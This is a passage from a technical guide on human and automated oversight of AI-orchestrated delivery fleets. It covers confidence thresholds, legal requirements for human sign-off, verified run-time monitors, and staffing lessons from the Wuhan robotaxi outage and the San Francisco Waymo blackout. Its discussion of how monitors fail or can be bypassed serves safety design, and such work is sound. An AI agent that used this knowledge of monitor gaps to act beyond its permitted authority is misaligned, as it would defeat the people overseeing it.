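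An operator can test each "propose and wait" row by asking supervisors what they would check before approving or rejecting a proposal. If they would check only the agent's summary, the sign-off adds delay but little protection. The operator should then give them better evidence, such as the original message or a camera view, or move the approval to an earlier stage.

### Letting the model's confidence decide

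A common way to reduce sign-off requests is to have the language model write a confidence estimate for each order. Orders above a threshold, say 90%, go out at once, and the rest go to a person. This works only if the estimates are reliable.

A model is calibrated if, at each confidence level, the share of its answers that are correct equals its stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 900 orders a confidence of 95%, and they go out without human review. About 45 of them will be wrong if the model is calibrated, but 90 will be wrong if only 90% are correct.

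Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured confidence on multiple-choice questions using the probabilities that the model assigned to each option. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 for the original model, but 0.074 after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that assistants trained on human feedback often had about half the calibration error when they stated their confidence in words instead.

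A model's stated confidence tends to be high whether or not its answer is right. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that most stated confidence values fell between 80% and 100%. They also measured how often a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. In one comparison, stated confidence scored 0.522, and methods that used the model's internal probabilities scored 0.605. A threshold based on either would let many wrong orders through and hold back many right ones.

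All three studies used older models, and none tested fleet orders. Xiong and colleagues found that more capable models did better, so current ones may be much more reliable. An operator can check this by grouping past orders by the model's stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

Even a perfectly calibrated model shouldn't have one threshold for everything, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Let H be the cost of a wrong order and W the cost of waiting for a person, and assume that the person would catch the mistake. Acting alone is then cheaper only if

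(1 − p) · H < W

If a misdirected parcel costs £10 and waiting for sign-off costs £1, the agent should act alone only when its confidence is above 90%. If returning a van with faulty brakes to service could do £1 million of harm and waiting costs £100, the threshold rises to 99.99%. Checking the 99.99% figure would take tens of thousands of past decisions, which a fleet of 40 vans won't have.

The model's confidence in an answer may also be high because it has misread the question. If it records the wrong gate as closed, its confidence is based on the same misreading. A model also has no basis for lowering its confidence when it accepts a false report from other software, like the one in Tuzov and colleagues' test.

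A safer design uses the model's confidence only to add sign-off requirements. Low confidence can move an order from "act and record" to "propose and wait", but high confidence never moves an order the other way. Supervisors therefore get more requests than they would under a simple threshold.

### Rules that require a person

An operator can't choose every class freely, since some laws already require a person. This was the position in early December 2026.

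| Rule | Status | What it reserves for people | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act | In force since July 2021 | Releasing a manoeuvre that would break traffic rules | No number |
| FAA Part 107 (US drones) | In force | Command of each flight | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver |
| FAA Part 108 (US drones beyond sight) | Proposed | Oversight of flights | No general number |
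| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, main duties postponed | Ability to override and stop; two people must confirm certain biometric matches | No number |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Published in December 2025, not binding | Safety decisions; most active control of equipment | No number |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text, under review | Approval of most autonomous weapons; choice of targets for semi-autonomous ones | No number |

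#### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a technical supervisor for driverless vehicles operating in approved areas. The supervisor must be a natural person who can switch off the driving function at any time.

The Act has its own version of "propose and wait". If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. If she doesn't approve the manoeuvre, the vehicle stays where it is. The vehicle must also refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

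A fleet orchestrator therefore can't approve such manoeuvres itself. The Act doesn't reserve ordinary dispatch decisions for humans, such as which van takes which parcel. It also doesn't set how many vehicles one supervisor may watch, so the operator has to justify the number it chooses.

#### The FAA's drone rules

In the United States, most commercial drones fly under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that a pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. Part 107 also limits each pilot to one drone at a time unless the FAA waives the limit. Three supervisors couldn't run the example fleet's 12 drones without a waiver.

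Part 108 would make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. As of 3 December, the rule had been under White House review since 10 July (AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, has indicated that the final version will closely follow the proposal (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

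Under the proposal, an operations supervisor is responsible for the whole operation, while flight coordinators oversee the flights. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, but the proposal sets no general limit on how many each coordinator can oversee.

The proposed rule does restrict which launch sites an agent could choose. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that flights would have to start from preselected, access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries. In the earlier blood-sample example, the agent sent a drone to collect the box from a van in a lay-by. The drone would have to take off again from an unapproved site, which the rule might not allow. An American operator should put "choose a new launch site" under "never act" until the final text is clear.

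The proposal would also require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. AVweb lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. That right of way doesn't justify skipping checks before a launch, since a pilot who doesn't know the drone is there can't yield to it.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to sign off on each order. The exception is remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

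Whether a fleet orchestrator counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The Act's list includes safety components used to manage road traffic, so software that controls traffic signals may qualify. It also includes systems that allocate work based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, which could cover an agent that gives routes to human drivers. Software that only assigns parcels to driverless vans may fall outside the list.

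The duties for systems on that list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. An operator who buys an orchestrator today may still be using it when the duties begin, so it makes sense to ask the supplier now for an override and a safe stop.

#### Guidance on operational technology

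Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as a depot's gates and chargers or a city's traffic signals. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025, is for operators of critical infrastructure. It has no legal force, but it is the most specific of these texts about language models. According to the guidance, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can be unreliable and make things up.

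The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, they can go through the approval process that engineers already use for changes. If it changes the control logic directly, the operator should define when a person must step in, such as when a reading passes a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. In a depot, the agent could suggest opening a gate, but a fixed program and a person would decide whether it is safe. The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which the operator switches back to a system without AI. The guidance gives no figure for how many gates, chargers or vehicles one person can watch.

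#### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to a military supply fleet without weapons. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must choose the individual target or a specific group of targets, rather than a general class such as one model of tank. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input, and most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need.

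An approved weapon requires a new review if its algorithms, missions or operating environment change substantially. Civilian fleets could apply the same rule to the authority table, so that an agent doesn't automatically keep its permissions when its language model is replaced.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no number of weapons per operator. Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition and that the United States has defended this vagueness, saying the right level depends on the circumstances. It also cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still makes the final decision to attack.

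The directive may soon change, because a White House memorandum has ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, Just Security reported in July 2026. Anyone relying on the 2023 version should check for a replacement. A Senate committee has also backed a draft law that would make the review process a legal requirement. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require ways for people to intervene and take manual control. Its own "never act" rule would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets.

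Written policy doesn't guarantee that people will be there to apply it. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, after surveying one official from each. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI encourages such monitoring. The office that helps teach staff about these guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

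## Setting limits the agent cannot override

The authority table gives no protection if the agent misreads it, so an operator also needs operating limits, which are rules on speed, location, separation and energy that software or hardware enforces and the agent can't change. Engineers often enforce these limits through run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor checks each order and a simple, verified controller takes over from the agent if an order would break a limit.

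"Verified" means that engineers have shown, by proof or exhaustive testing, that the program meets its specification. They can do this for a short program with fixed rules, but not for a language model with billions of parameters. The system therefore relies on the monitor and the controller to keep the machine within its limits, even if the agent's plan is wrong.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a closely related method called shielding, in which a filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible. If the agent orders a van to drive at 60 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50, a shield lowers the speed to 50. Run-time assurance instead hands control of the van to the verified controller, which might slow it down and pull over. Both methods act before the unsafe movement and do not depend on how the agent's model was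 trained.

A fleet needs safety checks in two places. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a decision gate for plans and an action gate for movements. The decision gate could run on the depot server and reject a route through a closed street. The action gate belongs on the van, where it can brake even if the van loses contact with the depot. The paper also recommends that monitors read explicit outputs, such as planned paths and control commands, rather than the model's internal data, so that the monitors are less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

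### When the monitor has to take over

The monitor must act while the verified controller can still succeed. For a drone flying towards the edge of its permitted area, that depends on its stopping distance,

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. At 15 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone covers 7.5 metres before it starts to slow and 22.5 metres while braking, which makes 30 metres.

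If the monitor checks the drone's position ten times a second, the drone moves 1.5 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to take over once the drone is within 31.5 metres of the edge, because by the next check the drone may be too close to stop in time. If the monitor took over only when the drone reached the edge, the drone would stop 30 metres outside.

| Conditions | Before braking | While braking | Total |
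|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 0.5 s reaction, 5 m/s² braking | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| Reaction takes 2 s | 30 m | 22.5 m | 52.5 m |
| Braking is half as strong | 7.5 m | 45 m | 52.5 m |
| Speed is 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

Weak braking adds as much stopping distance as the two-second reaction typical of the hosted language models described earlier. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* mentions incidents in which driverless mine trucks lost traction on wet roads. The monitor should assume the weakest braking possible for the weather and load, not the manufacturer's advertised figure.

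### Area, speed, separation and the age of data

The permitted area is a map of the streets and airspace a machine may use, including maximum heights. If satellite positioning can be five metres out, the drone's monitor has to take over five metres sooner, at 36.5 metres from the edge. The drone can then hover inside the area and fly to an approved pad. A van that stops at the boundary could block the road, so its controller should steer it off its route at the last permitted junction. The agent may shrink the map by adding a closure, but only a person may enlarge it. A van already inside a newly closed street needs a permitted way out.

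A speed limit should depend on how far away the sensors can detect an obstacle, as well as on the street. If a drone's camera detects a crane cable only 20 metres ahead, the drone can't stop in time from 15 metres a second, even with no reaction time. With a half-second reaction time, it would have to fly at 11.8 metres a second or slower. Fog or a dirty lens shortens the detection range, so the monitor has to lower the limit to match.

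The gap a machine needs depends on what the other machine does. If two vans drive one behind the other at 15 metres a second, the van behind needs 7.5 metres to cover its reaction time when the front van brakes normally, but 30 metres if the front van hits a wall and stops instantly. Two drones flying straight at each other, each at that speed, need 60 metres between them, plus a margin for position errors. These calculations only work for machines whose positions the monitor knows. Cyclists and loaders don't send their positions, so the van's own sensors have to detect them.

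The monitor should also check the age of the data behind an order. The time limits described earlier protect against late delivery, but a new order can still be based on old data. For example, a server may send a landing order at 14:50 because a picture from 14:44 showed an empty pad, but another drone may have landed there since. The monitor should judge the data's age by the oldest reading the order depends on, and treat a reading without a time stamp as too old.

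How recent data must be depends on how fast the thing it describes changes. A minute-old battery reading is usually recent enough for choosing a charger. But a loader walking at 1.5 metres a second may be 15 metres from where a ten-second-old image shows him. The system can reject that image or add at least 15 metres to the distance vans keep from where he last appeared.

Limits can also conflict. A drone in a strong headwind may have too little charge to reach any pad inside its permitted area. If the monitor rejects every landing site the drone can still reach, the drone will hover until its battery runs out. Engineers have to rank the limits beforehand, and they might decide that landing in an empty field just outside the area is better than falling onto a street inside it.

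### How much charge a recall needs

Suppose a storm forces the example fleet to recall all 12 drones at once. The two depots have four pads between them, and in an emergency staff clear each pad in 90 seconds instead of the usual five minutes. If the drones arrive together, four land immediately, four wait 90 seconds and the last four wait 180. Nobody knows at launch which drones will be last, so every drone needs enough charge to hover for 180 seconds, on top of what it needs to fly back and land.

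For n drones, p pads and a turnaround time T, the longest wait is

(⌈n/p⌉ − 1) · T

where ⌈n/p⌉ means n divided by p, rounded up. If one pad is out of use and the drones can share the other three, the longest wait rises to 270 seconds. If a whole depot closes, the last drones wait 450 seconds at the other one. An operator who reserves only 180 seconds therefore needs overflow sites, such as a fenced field, for the days when a pad fails.

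A reserve for 180 seconds of hovering takes up about a sixth of a 50-watt-hour battery if hovering uses 165 watts, the flight power assumed in the wildfire simulation. The operator could instead allow at most eight drones in the air at once, which would halve the longest wait to 90 seconds but leave four drones idle on a busy afternoon.

Each drone's monitor can enforce the reserve by sending the drone home when its charge falls to the required level, even if the agent has just ordered another delivery. But a drone can't determine how many others will need a pad, so the depot server has to enforce the limit on launches. If each depot uses only its own six drones and two pads, the longest wait is still 180 seconds, and the two servers don't need to communicate.

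### Keeping people and driverless trucks apart in mines

Mines with driverless haul trucks usually control who may enter the area where the trucks work, and put tracking equipment in the vehicles that people drive there. Even so, a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*, the driver didn't know the truck would turn into his path, and the truck was going too fast to avoid him. He escaped with minor injuries.

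PACE Today reports that the water cart's driver had a system for monitoring the trucks' paths but still didn't know what this truck was about to do. The mine also had inadequate procedures for managing changes to the roads in the trucks' control system. A depot can make the same mistake if someone changes a van route on the server without telling the loaders.

After the collision, Western Australia approved a code of practice for driverless mining. The version from WorkSafe Western Australia (2025) covers trucks, loaders, drills and dozers in surface and underground mines. The code is guidance, but an inspector may refer to an approved code when ordering a mine to improve or stop its work.

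A barrier protects people better than a display, because a display only works if someone looks at it. In a depot, opening the pedestrian gate could cut drive power to the vans in that yard until the loader has left and closed the gate. The agent would have no command to restore power. The gate switch needs regular testing, though, because people who trust a safeguard can become less careful. The BBC reports that some mine workers become so sure driverless equipment will stop that they start putting themselves at risk.

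Stopped machines can be dangerous too. A union co-ordinator told the BBC about a driverless train that ran into the back of a broken-down one.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, an elevated road without traffic lights, while other vehicles passed on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out.

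*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other drivers rear-ending some of the stationary cars. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The app still showed trips as running normally, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), so the system that reported the cars' status apparently didn't check how old its data was.

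In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*, a passenger says that after almost two hours his car drove itself to the side of the road. This is especially relevant to the design of fallbacks because at least that car could still move, though the account doesn't show whether it could have done so safely at the start.

#### What caused it

There are two main explanations. Experts quoted by Internet Info Agency suspected a broken communication link, and a commentary in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) claims that the cars lost contact with the cloud and followed their minimum-risk strategy of stopping where they were. Carscoops (2026) instead relays Nikkei Asia's account that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop on the spot and collect data. Carscoops attributes this to one unnamed source and puts the number of cars at about 200. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* calls the engineers' order a preliminary finding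 of the investigation and says a final report was due by the end of May.

By 5 September, Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The explanation involving the engineers is more specific but rests on second-hand reports. The two accounts would call for different repairs to Baidu's systems, since in one a person's order stopped the cars and in the other an automatic response did. In both, the cars stopped in moving traffic for a reason unrelated to the road around them.

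#### How regulators responded

Carscoops reports that four national authorities met eight companies and told them to carry out a "comprehensive self-inspection". China also stopped issuing new permits, so companies couldn't add cars or enter new cities, according to Bloomberg, cited in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Services elsewhere could continue. An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to CNN Portugal's *Deixaram passageiros retidos após imobilização repentina* (2026). Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly in the suburbs.

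The mandatory Chinese standard due in July 2027 sets a stricter goal than simply stopping the vehicle. A Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself without relying on a driver as backup, should move to a safe area that doesn't obstruct traffic, as Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, explains in 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition is looser and can include a stop in a traffic lane. The Chinese standard matters to delivery fleets because it covers goods vehicles as well as passenger cars. According to the commentary in 凤凰网, the draft required vehicles to use their own systems to handle an unstable link or a loss of remote assistance.

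### Fallbacks for a whole fleet

Stopping reduces risk when the machine is somewhere other traffic can easily avoid it. If a car loses its connection in the middle lane of a fast road, stopping there is more dangerous than driving on, because a lorry could hit it from behind. A van that has lost only its connection can still detect its surroundings and steer, so it should drive to the next lay-by or side street. It should stop in its lane only if it can no longer drive safely, for instance because its sensors or driving computer have failed.

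The van should check an order to stop in the same way. If it is on a ring road when the depot sends "halt", its monitor can change the order to "leave at the next exit and park", unless there is an obstacle ahead or someone on board has pressed an emergency button. This gives the depot less control over when and where a van stops. If engineers discover that the vans can't detect pedestrians, they will want every van to stop immediately, so they need a separate order for that, with its own sign-off.

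Wuhan also shows how a shared fallback can turn one fault into a common-cause failure. Suppose each of the example fleet's 40 vans has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping in a lane on any given day. If the failures are independent, two vans will stop on the same day about once every three and a half years. But if all 40 stop whenever the server fails, a single fault can block 40 roads, however reliable each van is. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco similarly stopped many of Waymo's driverless taxis.

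Sending every van home can cause problems too. If 20 vans return to one depot together and its gate admits one every 30 seconds, the last van waits nine and a half minutes in the street. During normal operation, the server could give each van its own stopping place and update it every few minutes, so the vans would already have different places to go if the link failed. Engineers can reduce the risk further by sending any new fleet-wide command to one parked van first.

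### What tests of monitors have found

Recent tests of monitors for robots directed by language models mostly involve laboratories, household-style tasks and simulations, so their results may not carry over to a depot. In the most striking result, the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reports that a system called Safety Guardrails cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. The high starting rate suggests that the researchers chose commands likely to produce unsafe plans, and ordinary fleet orders should produce far fewer. Still, missing up to one unsafe plan in forty would be too many for orders that move vans near people.

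Safety Guardrails also repairs unsafe plans, changing them as little as possible, so that the robot can continue. But the robot may then carry out a plan that nobody proposed. If a supervisor approved the original plan, the repaired one should go back to her whenever it changes something she checked, such as the landing site.

*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors. In one example, a robot's controller proposes a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite and release poisonous chlorine gas, and the monitor blocks it before the robot moves. A monitor that checked only the arm's speed and position would have allowed the transfer. A fleet could turn a written rule such as "no van leaves bay 3 while the roller door is moving" into a check in the same way. But someone has to think of the hazard first, and a person still has to confirm that the software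 has converted the rule correctly.

A safety monitor can also fail by blocking too much. If it rejected every order, it would never let an unsafe one through, but the fleet would deliver nothing and supervisors would soon look for ways to switch it off. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) tests a system called SafeGate on 230 made-up robot tasks, 30 simulated household scenes and real robots. SafeGate can authorise, reject or defer a task, and the researchers compare its decisions with labels that mark each task as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. This is a better test than a single accuracy score because it can show when the system rejects safe tasks. For a fleet, "defer" could mean moving the order to "propose and wait".

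According to the survey, a system called SanDRA calculates where a vehicle could end up after each proposed action and allows only actions that keep it within safe bounds. The stopping-distance check is a simple version of this. Both are reliable only if their assumptions hold, so a calculation that assumes dry brakes cannot show that an action is safe on a wet road.

Another system, SAFER, uses a second language model to check the planner's work. Such a model may catch problems that no rule covers, but it can misinterpret the same things the planner does, so it should supplement a fixed-rule monitor, not replace it.

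### Orders that pass every check

A monitor that checks only route, separation and battery charge won't catch every bad decision the agent makes. If the agent sends a drone with blood samples to the wrong hospital, the monitor will not intervene as long as the drone stays inside the permitted area, keeps its distance and has enough charge. The agent could also use the last charged drone for a parcel ten minutes before a hospital needs it, or park a van legally where it blocks a wheelchair ramp.

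*Modular Safety Guardrails* separates action safety, such as keeping a margin against collisions, from decision safety, which includes whether a choice suits the situation. A short program with fixed rules is good at action safety, but it can handle decision safety only where someone can reduce the decision to a fact the program can look up. For example, the program could check that the drone's destination matches the one on the booking, or refuse a parcel flight that would leave a depot without a charged drone.

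Each such rule makes the monitor longer and harder to verify, so the operator should add one only where a mistake could do serious harm and the monitor has reliable data to check. For other bad decisions, the fleet has to rely on the authority table, the caps and its supervisors.

If the account of the engineers' order in Wuhan is right, the order would also have passed the limits on area, speed and energy, because a stationary car stays inside its permitted area, breaks no speed limit and uses little charge. To catch the order, the monitor would have needed a rule about where a car may stop.

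## Staffing human supervision

Some bad orders will pass every automatic check, and some machines will stop because they can't determine whether it is safe to continue. An operator needs people for both problems, but the jobs are different. Someone at a desk can help a van deal with a closed road but can't recharge its battery.

### Who can do what

| Job | What the person can do | What the person can't do |
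|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Answer a vehicle's question or suggest a path | Steer or brake |
| Remote driver | Steer, brake and accelerate over a radio link | Drive safely when the link is slow or fails |
| Dispatch supervisor | Approve or reverse orders, stop new jobs, recall machines | Free a vehicle that can't move |
| Field crew | Drive, tow, charge or repair a machine on the spot | Arrive faster than the traffic allows |

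In 2026, American companies described their remote staff in replies to Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, lets its assistants give only information and advice. A lorry follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so, and if nobody answers, it should pull off the motorway by itself. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take over a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

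Waymo told the senator in a letter that it has never used remote drivers. It does have a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training.

Both the letter and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The assistants answer questions from the cars rather than watching them. The software passes each question to a free assistant, who answers it and then takes the next one from any car in the fleet. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and half in the United States, where a senior team handles collisions, police and towing. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that after a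 car hit a student, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

The letter also gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures cover only transmission. A complete answer, including the time the assistant needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

Transmission delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. At 10 miles an hour, a car moves 2.2 metres in the half second it takes for a picture to reach the driver and her command to return, at 250 milliseconds each way. The same delay makes little difference when a stationary car needs a remote worker to confirm that a road is open. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research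 or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

A dispatch supervisor oversees the whole fleet. She can keep vans out of a district where the signals have failed, while a remote assistant deals only with the van that needs help. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, staff also monitor how busy the remote assistants are. If the assistants are overstretched, Zoox says it will bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or put fewer cars on the road.

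### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a human assistant and waits for the answer before going.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check out of caution during its early deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages. This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed and cars waiting for answers stood in traffic.

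The following times come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
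| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own sites have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
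| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars |

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once, probably because the cars still had to cross dark signals to reach a parking place or depot. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

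At some point between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both report this as more than 1,500 cars, but one car can stop several times. Waymo adds that some of the stops happened because cars were stuck in traffic, not because they were at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 that ended when someone retrieved the car.

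Waymo didn't release these figures at first. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative cited trade secrets when asked for them on 9 January. Waymo published them three weeks later.

### How the queue forms

Waymo hasn't published how often its cars request help, and Senator Markey's office says all seven companies it asked refused to disclose this. The calculation below therefore uses invented figures. Suppose 800 cars are driving in one city, 70 assistants serve only those cars, and each answer takes one minute.

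On an ordinary day, each car sends one help request an hour. The resulting 800 requests an hour take 800 minutes to handle, which keeps about 13 assistants busy.

During a blackout, each car sends one request for help every eight minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute. The assistants can answer only 70, so at first the queue grows by about 30 cars a minute.

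The queue grows more slowly as more cars stop, because a stopped car can't reach another dark signal and send a new request until an assistant answers its last one. The queue settles when requests fall to 70 a minute, the rate at which assistants answer them. This happens when 560 cars are moving, since 560 ÷ 8 = 70. Of the 240 stopped cars, 70 are being helped and 170 are waiting. At 70 answers a minute, each car waits about 2.4 minutes before an assistant starts on its request.

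For N cars, A assistants, T minutes per answer and D minutes of driving between requests, the wait is

W = N·T/A − D − T

If the result is below zero, no lasting queue forms. With these figures, a queue starts once cars request help more than once every 10.4 minutes of driving. The formula assumes that requests arrive evenly, but in practice they come in bunches, so some cars will wait even at lower request rates.

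A dispatch supervisor who watches only the number of requests could miss the backlog, because requests level off at 70 a minute while 240 cars stand in the road. Her screen should show how many cars are waiting and for how long.

The real blackout was milder than this example. Every request in the example stops a car for 3.4 minutes, including the time to answer it, so the fleet would make 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in about 23 minutes. Waymo's cars took 11 hours to make that many.

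More staff are only one way to shorten the queue.

| Change to the blackout example | Assistants busy | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 of 70 | 240 |
| 20 more assistants | 89 of 90 | 89 |
| Cars ask half as often | 47 of 70 | 47 |
| Answers take 30 seconds | 47 of 70 | 47 |
| Half the cars leave the road | 44 of 70 | 44 |

Average demand is a poor guide to staffing. On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry or roadworks, so the number of busy assistants stays near 13 and a team of 25 would almost always be enough. But during a blackout, every car needs help with the same problem in the same hour, and the fleet needs 89 assistants. The operator should list the events that could make many machines request help at once, such as a blackout, a flood or a faulty map update, and estimate the number of requests in each.

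Small fleets can be affected more. The example fleet's three supervisors take two minutes per request, so a queue forms if each of the 40 vans sends more than about one request per 25 minutes of driving. If each van sent a request after every eight minutes of driving, only 12 would be moving, and the others would wait almost 17 minutes for a supervisor.

A company with cars in several cities can share its remote assistants across those cities, as Waymo does. That helps when only one city has a blackout. But unless the company reserves some assistants for the other cities, cars there wait in the same queue.

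### What changed after the blackout

Waymo says it has since given its cars more information about power cuts, so that they cross dark signals with fewer requests. It can mark a region as blacked out, and an alert warns staff when requests about failed signals suddenly rise. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

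Waymo's cars now request help less often, which can shorten the queue as much as a large increase in staff would. But the change applies to dark traffic signals. An earthquake could raise other questions, such as whether a cracked road is safe to use, and the cars might all need an assistant again.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that the blackout was a warning and that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both argue that companies should need further permits as their fleets grow. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, and for exercises that test them.

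The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the CPUC said they were looking into the blackout. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, after a revision that began in 2024. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, explains that the DMV can now cut a company's fleet, area or hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The briefing says Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot, but it omits the cars that crews had to retrieve.

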